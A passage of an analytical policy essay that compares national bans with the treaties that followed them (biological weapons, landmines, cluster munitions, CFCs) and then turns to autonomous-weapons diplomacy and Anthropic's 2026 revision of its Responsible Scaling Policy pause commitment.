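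Rosatom's own lead may not last. OSW counts no binding contract for a new foreign project in the past five years, while CSIS counts one, with Uzbekistan in 2024. But Rosatom's chief executive told President Putin in August 2026 that the company had agreements for 17 more units abroad (Aris, 2026, *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more*), though such agreements often come to nothing. Turkey, its most dependent new customer, is considering South Korea for its second plant and China for its third. If Russia can no longer afford to lend so generously, Chinese companies are well placed to win Rosatom's customers.

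## National bans that came before treaties, and what happened when rivals did not comply

Austria and Italy voted against nuclear power, but few other countries followed their example. Some other unilateral bans look more successful. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and less than three years later governments began signing a convention against them. Belgium outlawed antipersonnel mines in 1995, two years before 122 countries signed a treaty banning them. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used ozone-destroying gases, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited those gases worldwide.

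This order of events suggests that the national bans led to the treaties but doesn't prove it. Many governments will be willing to give up a nearly useless weapon or a chemical with a cheap substitute, and whichever acts first will look like a leader. It helps to know whether treaty talks had already begun, whether other governments changed their positions after the ban, and what they did when complying began to hurt their interests.

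### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would confine its research to defence. He cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. Neither promise was conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

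Nixon's exact reasons for renouncing biological weapons remain unclear. A six-month review by the National Security Council had concluded that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The country could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would use them to answer one. But secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a book review, suggests that planners feared hostile poorer countries would adopt biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons had little military use. According to the review, the Vietnam War probably influenced him too, because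 the United States was under heavy criticism for spraying herbicides there.

The official explanation and the review's are compatible. Germ weapons added little to a US arsenal that already held thousands of nuclear warheads, but they could have greatly strengthened a country that had none. The United States therefore stood to gain if everyone gave them up and risked little by going first. In Perrow's terms, its nuclear weapons were a readily available alternative, though a grim one.

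Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Nixon's decision probably mattered because the United States could hardly have supported the British draft while still producing the weapons. The other obstacle was the Soviet Union's insistence that a treaty also cover chemical weapons, which it dropped in March 1971.

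The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This weakness seemed tolerable partly because many officials thought the weapons were hardly worth cheating for.

In the early 1970s, scientists led by the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better biological weapons. The leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the secret weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the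 truth until Boris Yeltsin did in 1992.

The Soviet expansion is hard to blame on American restraint, because the Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, regardless of American policy. Many Soviet officials also never believed that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had dismissed Nixon's announcement as a trick. The renunciation was genuine, but Moscow had no way to check it, so it did little to reassure Soviet officials.

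The United States did not go back to germ weapons when it learned how badly the Soviet Union had cheated. It still had its nuclear deterrent, so its reason for giving up the weapons in 1969 still held in 1992. But a nuclear deterrent does not protect against an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, and a more contagious germ could have spread far beyond Soviet borders.

### Mines and cluster munitions

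An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, and can do so decades after a war ends. In the early 1990s, governments discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The states that used mines most would accept only modest limits. Meanwhile, some governments acted alone. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, Belgium passed the first national law against them in March 1995, and Norway's parliament called for a total ban that year.

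In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a meeting of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. As Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, he ended it by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. A coalition of small and middle powers then worked with campaigners and chose to negotiate outside the forum that required consensus. That let them write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, but the ban did not bind the states whose objections they had avoided. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined.

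Belgium's law cannot have had much direct effect on this outcome, since no army's decision depended on Belgium's, but it was valuable as an example. The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners succeeded partly by reversing the burden of proof, so that armies had to show why they needed mines. Campaigners could ask for that proof more easily once a NATO member had decided to do without them.

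The low military value of mines to most early members also helps explain why they joined the ban. Most of them expected no invasion, while many of the states that stayed out had hostile neighbours. The United States was committed to defending South Korea, whose border with the North was heavily mined. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, waited until 2012 to join and then destroyed about a million mines.

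The history of cluster munitions was similar. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. Belgium banned them in February 2006, and Norway suspended their use that June. Israel fired large numbers into southern Lebanon during that summer's war, and in November the consensus forum again failed to agree on a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they signed a convention there in December 2008. The link between national restraint and treaty is closer here, because the government that had stopped using the weapon also organised the negotiations. More than 110 states belong to the convention, but the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine do not, and from July 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions.

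### What the mine ban changed

The clearest effects of the mine treaty are on production and stocks. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the organisations that campaigned for both treaties, more than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped. Four of those 40 are outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The survey still lists twelve states as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines from their stocks.

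Trade had almost disappeared as well, though the United States found its export moratorium easy to reverse. The moratorium had lasted 32 years when President Joe Biden's government announced two shipments of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, in November and December 2024, even though its own policy of June 2022 ruled out such transfers. The Monitor took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after President Donald Trump's government relaxed the rules, and took it off again in 2022.

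Changes in casualties are harder to attribute to the treaty. The Monitor recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but 6,929 in 2025. The treaty does not account for the whole decline, because several wars in heavily mined countries had ended. Most of the later increase does not reflect a failure of the treaty either. Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, had half of the 2025 casualties, with 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, also make improvised mines, which caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024.

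As with Germany's reactors, the fair comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can estimate that precisely for mines, because wars are much less regular than power markets. But armies would probably have laid some of the 55 million mines that were destroyed, and those can no longer injure anyone.

### Russia's neighbours take mines back

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

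The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states gave their reasons in a joint statement in March 2025, saying that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a changing situation. President Alexander Stubb cited Finland's long border with Russia, which had never joined the treaty, and the way Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

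Their armed forces had recently seen less need for mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces described them as neither critical nor necessary. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces said that more modern weapons could do the job better, that mines were ineffective against heavily armed mechanised units, and that minefields needed constant watching. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Three months later, Estonia's defence minister recommended leaving.

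Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, thinks the governments want to show voters that they are doing something about Russia. She doubts that mines are much use in a war dominated by drones. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's case study of Finland, *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), instead attributes the country's change of position mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy.

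Estonia's quick change of position is hard to explain by battlefield lessons alone. By December 2024 its commanders had been studying the war in Ukraine for nearly three years and still advised staying in the treaty. Trump's return to office the next month was a more obvious change. If governments near Russia became less sure of American help, weapons they could make and use themselves, such as mines, would have become more attractive even if they worked no better than before. Estonian cabinet papers would test this explanation better than the timing does, and they may show other reasons.

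Russia's refusal to join cannot by itself explain the withdrawals. All five countries joined the treaty while Russia stayed outside it, and they kept to the ban for years. They left when they came to believe that Russia might attack them. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, which it had helped to create. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the thinly populated far north.

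The treaty's exit rules also encourage governments to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country at war when the six months end stays bound until the war ends. A government that thinks it may want mines therefore has to leave in peacetime. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. *Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine was using and producing mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

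By late 2026 some of the countries that had left the treaty were rearming. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, more than a quarter of the total that the treaty's members have destroyed. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) describes Finland's plans. The country expects to start production in 2028, although Stubb has promised that it will not lay mines in peacetime. *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (UNN, 2026) reports that Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and producing munitions after its exit.

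The treaty still has 162 members. Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own, which shows that a country under threat may still choose to give up mines. But restraint may also be weakening among states outside the treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found satellite evidence suggesting that American aircraft dropped mines in Iran in 2026. The White House would not comment.

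### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and spray cans accounted for about half of American use. American consumers had begun to avoid CFC sprays before the government banned most of them in 1978. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper, or sell pumps and roll-ons.

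Sweden, Canada and Norway banned CFC sprays at about the same time. They had the same research and the same cheap substitutes, so there is little reason to think they were simply following the United States. The European Community, whose companies exported large amounts of CFCs, only modestly cut its use of them in sprays. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 peak.

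When treaty talks began, each side proposed limits it already met. The countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted a worldwide spray ban, which would have cost them nothing more. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of spare production capacity, wanted a cap on that capacity. Washington had a reason to want a common rule because of its own ban, but that ban gave Europe no reason to accept the American version.

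The ban helped indirectly. American CFC producers knew that their government had regulated them alone once, and environmental lawyers were suing to make it do so again. Companies that expected stricter rules at home had reason to want the same rules for their European competitors. In September 1986, an industry group and DuPont, the largest producer, accepted international limits. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the work as a treaty became more likely. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had also made delay harder to defend, although scientists did not yet agree on its cause.

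The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what would happen if the United States made the Montreal Protocol's cuts alone. Its 1988 figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, show both the attraction and the limits of acting without others:

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
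| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been about 65 times its costs, because Americans would have gained decades of better protection. But emissions mix throughout the atmosphere, and the agency assumed that other countries would keep increasing theirs. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as if the United States had done nothing.

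### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987. It first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting to them, and finally refuse products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers as others joined.

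Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 35 a year, and that staying out of the treaty costs it 10 in lost trade for each member. The country will stay out if the treaty has three members, because it loses only 30, but will join if there are four, because it would otherwise lose 40. The next country would then lose 50 by staying out. If all the others are in the same position, a treaty with three members stays small, while one with four grows until every country belongs. The economist Scott Barrett has made an argument of this kind about the Montreal Protocol. Its negotiators reduced the danger of a small start by delaying the treaty's effect until countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

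South Korea is a common example of this pressure. It was building its own CFC industry but also exported large numbers of appliances and cars, and it joined the protocol in 1992. Money also mattered. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Making large amounts of a CFC eventually leaves evidence in the air over other countries. The Soviet biological programme left no comparable evidence until an accident killed people in Sverdlovsk,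 and even then Moscow could deny the cause for thirteen years.

### When others follow and when bans fail

These three cases make lone bans look more influential than they usually are, because all three ended in treaties. Austria's ban on nuclear power did not lead to a treaty, and a complete list would include many other laws that no other country copied. Even in these three cases, the national ban was not enough to produce the treaty. Nixon's renunciation removed an obstacle to a British proposal. Belgium's laws gave campaigners a useful example, and Norway later organised the talks on cluster munitions. The American spray ban gave American companies a reason to support worldwide limits.

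Other countries seem most likely to follow when they can easily give up the activity too. Cheap propellants made this easy for spray cans, and most of the mine treaty's members faced no likely invader. Where giving up the activity is hard, the first country's example does little unless something also penalizes refusal. The Montreal Protocol did this through trade restrictions, but that method would be much harder to use for a weapon. A state that fears invasion will not give up its mines for better access to trade, and governments that depend on an ally's protection are unlikely to stop trading with it over its mines. The same problem limits what a treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve if the strongest military powers stayed out.

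A threatened country is most likely to abandon its ban when it begins to doubt its alternatives to the banned weapon. The United States never needed germ weapons to deter the Soviet Union, so it could keep its promise after discovering Soviet cheating. Finland and the Baltic states had relied on other weapons and on help from allies. Once they doubted that these would be enough, they again saw a use for the mines that their own commanders had called unnecessary.

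## Autonomous weapons: national policies without a treaty

No country appears to have outlawed autonomous weapons for its own forces the way Belgium outlawed antipersonnel mines in 1995. Dozens of governments want a treaty against at least some of these weapons, but calling for one commits them to nothing if no treaty is adopted. A few military powers have published limits on how they will use the weapons, but they worded those limits so that they could still build most of what they wanted.

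An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers into a target by video is not autonomous in this sense, and neither is software that only suggests targets to officers. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. If officers then decided what to attack, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected that system.

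### What governments have promised not to do

Existing law requires every army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Few governments have added their own limits.

In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles are exempt from review. The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright,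 and the Pentagon can change it without Congress's approval.

In September 2026 governments met in Geneva to prepare for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty whose members had failed to agree on a mine ban in the 1990s. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, the American delegation suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, but did not name any weapon the United States would give up.

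Britain has said for years that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. But British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, so this position ruled out very little that anyone could build. Britain has been more helpful in the treaty talks, where it supported requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed that phrase, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. The Americans objected that the phrase was new and that existing law did not require it.

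China has favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Among other things, a weapon must be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what its makers expected. Militaries would have little reason to want such a weapon. China has also not offered to stop developing autonomous weapons, and at the September meeting it asked only for a next step that everyone could accept.

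Russia promises nothing beyond existing law. Its delegation told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Israel stressed that the text under discussion did not settle whether any future rules would be binding, and also offered no limit of its own.

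Ukraine's position on a treaty has apparently changed. It abstained in a 2024 UN General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024). By November 2026 it was among the countries that supported a new treaty or would accept one, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua. Ukraine has not offered to give up the weapons alone, which would be very different from joining a treaty that also bound Russia.

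The states that call for prohibition have promised little about their own forces. Austria, Brazil and New Zealand have described what a treaty should say. Austria says that humans must always remain in control of these weapons, Brazil wants a legally binding protocol, and New Zealand wants one that prohibits some systems and regulates the others. Belgium's parliament came closer to acting alone in July 2018, when it passed a resolution asking the government to work for a ban and to keep such weapons out of Belgian operations. But a resolution is weaker than the criminal law Belgium had passed against mines.

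### Jamming, cost and speed

Radio jamming gives armies in Ukraine their most pressing reason to automate. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. The link often fails just before impact, because jammers are strongest near the troops they protect and because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. Many drones in the war have technology that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones.

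Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under most definitions, because the pilot chose the target. It would become one if the software searched for targets itself, or chose a new target after losing the first. The camera and computer could be the same in both cases, so an investigator who found the wreck might not be able to tell whether the pilot or the software had chosen the target.

Two Ukrainian cases show how hard it is to verify whether a weapon attacked autonomously. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. These would be autonomous attacks, but the claim comes from the company selling the drone. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks against Russian air bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot, while other Ukrainian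 accounts mentioned software that could take over if the signal failed. Videos of burning bombers prove that the attack worked, but they don't show whether a pilot or software was steering at the end.

There is good evidence that drones in Ukraine steer themselves towards targets that people have chosen, and much weaker evidence that they choose targets themselves. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report carried by CNA, similarly cites activists who told the agency that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances, but not widely.

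Guidance also lowers the cost of each target destroyed. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that it raised the share of drones hitting their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to about 70 or 80 per cent. If a drone costs $500 and 15 per cent of drones hit, each hit takes nearly seven drones and costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $100 to each drone and raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, a hit costs about $800. Bondar interviewed people in Ukraine's drone industry, who have an incentive to give optimistic figures. But even at a hit rate of 40 per cent, a hit would cost $1,500, less than half the original figure, and the army would also need far fewer flights by trained pilots.

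Speed matters most in defence. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in about 33 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes about 11. If a dozen arrive together, a crew cannot approve every shot. Warships have therefore carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, with limits on what they attack, where and for how long.

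### Does giving them up invite defeat?

The case against giving up autonomous weapons starts from their military advantages. An army that requires human approval for every attack will lose more drones to jamming, spend more on each target and fail to stop some missiles, while its rival will accept none of these handicaps. The country that cares more about civilians could then lose to one that cares less, which would leave civilians worse off.

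This argument applies only if a country gives up all autonomous weapons at once, which hardly any government proposes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. A country that followed this advice could keep its missile defences and its drones that steer themselves into a vehicle a pilot has chosen.

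The uses a country would give up are probably among the least valuable to most armies. Commanders already have reason to avoid an unpredictable weapon, because it might attack their own troops. Attacks on people are also hard to automate well. A tank has a distinctive shape, and nearly every tank on a battlefield is a lawful target, but a camera may not be able to tell whether a man is a soldier, a civilian holding a tool, or a soldier trying to surrender.

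An army can sometimes overcome jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, so it is no use for a strike hundreds of kilometres away.

The reply is less convincing for Ukraine than for Austria. Drones in Ukraine hunt individual soldiers as well as vehicles, and Ukraine is short of infantry. Machines that watched a stretch of the front and attacked anyone who crossed it would save soldiers Ukraine cannot easily replace. These machines would be even more valuable if jamming cut the radio link well before a pilot could see a target, because software would then have to find the target as well as follow it.

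A threatened country could limit this risk by keeping the technology but forbidding its use. If a drone's software already follows targets, letting it choose them may require an update rather than a new factory. The country would still need to test the software and train its crews, but this would be much faster than Italy's return to nuclear power. Because the promise would be easier to reverse, it would also be less reassuring to a rival, who cannot see from outside which software the drones are running.

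### Four years of votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, usually votes on autonomous weapons resolutions before the full Assembly does. Neither vote is binding. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. The earlier figures come from a UN record and Human Rights Watch. The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

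| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of a draft text "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 for, 5 against | – |

Support stayed at around 160 states while the request grew from a report to negotiations. Some press reports, including Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026), say the October 2026 vote took place in the General Assembly. But the ICRC's statement, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), shows the vote was in the First Committee.

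The group of opponents changed more than the vote total did. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in the First Committee in 2023. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it in the full Assembly, while China, India and Israel abstained. In October 2026 Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it.

The United States had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. Donald Trump's return to office may explain part of the change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that by November 2025 his government was also opposing two broader resolutions on military AI. But the resolutions had changed too. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 version left out treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States under Joe Biden, vigorously opposed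 them. Both governments resisted a binding treaty, but only Trump's had to vote on a text that called for negotiations, so the votes alone cannot show how much American policy changed.

### What the Geneva conference decided

The General Assembly can ask for negotiations by majority vote, but under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons any of the 128 members can block a decision. The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons ended three years of work on 5 September 2026 by agreeing on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is and states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

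States reached consensus after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. For anyone who shares the ICRC's view that unpredictable weapons should be prohibited, the most serious loss is predictability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of their fundamental changes at the last minute.

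Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

News reports differ over who stopped them. Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, while the Associated Press named only Russia and the United States as examples. According to LB.ua, the Guardian reported that Russia actively obstructed the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules. These accounts are compatible, and Israel's UN vote a month earlier makes its opposition in Geneva easy to believe. Russia seems to have done most to slow the conference. Its procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The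 News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Negotiators reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Campaigners called the new mandate watered down.

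The decision goes further than the previous mandate, which the CCW (2025) records as asking only for "a set of elements of an instrument". Governments have moved from listing what an agreement might contain to drafting one. But the outcome is closer to what the United States described in September than to what the seven states wanted. The American delegation said then that developing an instrument would almost certainly take a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. The states that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 will still be able to block one in 2028.

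Supporters of a treaty have two ways around them. Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of its members, which now means at least 65 states, to call a conference on a new protocol. Panama mentioned this option in September, by which time 76 states, including 70 members, had said they were ready to negotiate. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol the same way governments adopted the convention in 1980, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations, but one state could still stop them from finishing.

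Willing states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as the opponents of mines did. In September, Singapore raised the main objection, that a binding agreement could hardly be effective without the states best able to build and use the weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving them out of the convention.

### Who can afford to do without

The seven states that made the Geneva proposal have little obvious need for autonomous weapons. None of them is likely to be invaded, and Panama has no army. The three most prominent opponents are much more active militarily. Russia is fighting in Ukraine, and in 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

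Countries near Russia fit the same pattern, except for Finland. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all abstained in the 2024 vote at the General Assembly, and all have since left the mine treaty. Finland left that treaty too but did not abstain on autonomous weapons. It was also one of 44 states listed in a joint paper to the convention's members by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), which had been pressing for negotiations. The list also included France, Germany and Pakistan.

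Pakistan almost certainly cares about military advantage, since its rival India is much larger and richer. A country in that position may want a treaty because it expects to lose an arms race. A treaty that bound both countries would restrain India as well as Pakistan, whereas Pakistan would gain no protection by stopping alone. Finland could reason the same way about Russia. A government's support for a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it could do without autonomous weapons, and even weaker evidence that it would give them up before its rivals do.

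Even the countries with the least need for autonomous attacks on people, such as Austria and New Zealand, have not banned them by law. Either country would lose almost nothing by doing so, because it is unlikely to need such attacks and could repeal the law. Some governments may want to keep their options open while the technology changes, or to be able to buy the same equipment as their allies. They may also think that a national law would not affect the weapons they fear, which belong to others. But campaigners could use such a law as an example, as they did with Belgium's mine law.

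## AI companies that held back in 2026, and what their rivals did

No country has stopped developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) while its rivals continued. The closest available evidence comes from several AI companies that gave something up in 2026.

Companies are only partly comparable to countries. Neither can control whether competitors take over an activity it gives up. But a company will probably lose ground faster, because its customers can often switch to another supplier's model within days and its engineers can change employers without moving. A country can also stop every developer on its territory at once, which no company can do. A company that falls behind loses money, while a country may become less able to defend itself. The experience of companies can therefore show how quickly rivals fill a commercial gap, but it is much weaker evidence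 of whether a government could live with the military risk.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are late.

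Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which grew over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the changes. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

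Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

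Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

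Anthropic's case for version 3.0 rests on displacement, which it had not observed. The policy says that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, repeats the sentence. By the earlier formula, a pause makes the world more dangerous only if dk is above 1, so rivals would have to take up much of the work and do it considerably less safely. Anthropic did not estimate d or k.

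Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the new policy gave better evidence for a different problem. The company says that its models had become hard to place on either side of a threshold. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A larger laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the safeguards planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a report by the research institute RAND that says protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

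### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, does not think a commitment to pause alone was ever a good idea. He argues that some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thinks that if the evidence of danger were still ambiguous, the public would see the pause as a false alarm and be less willing to listen later. He objects to promising a lone pause in advance but doesn't rule one out in every situation.

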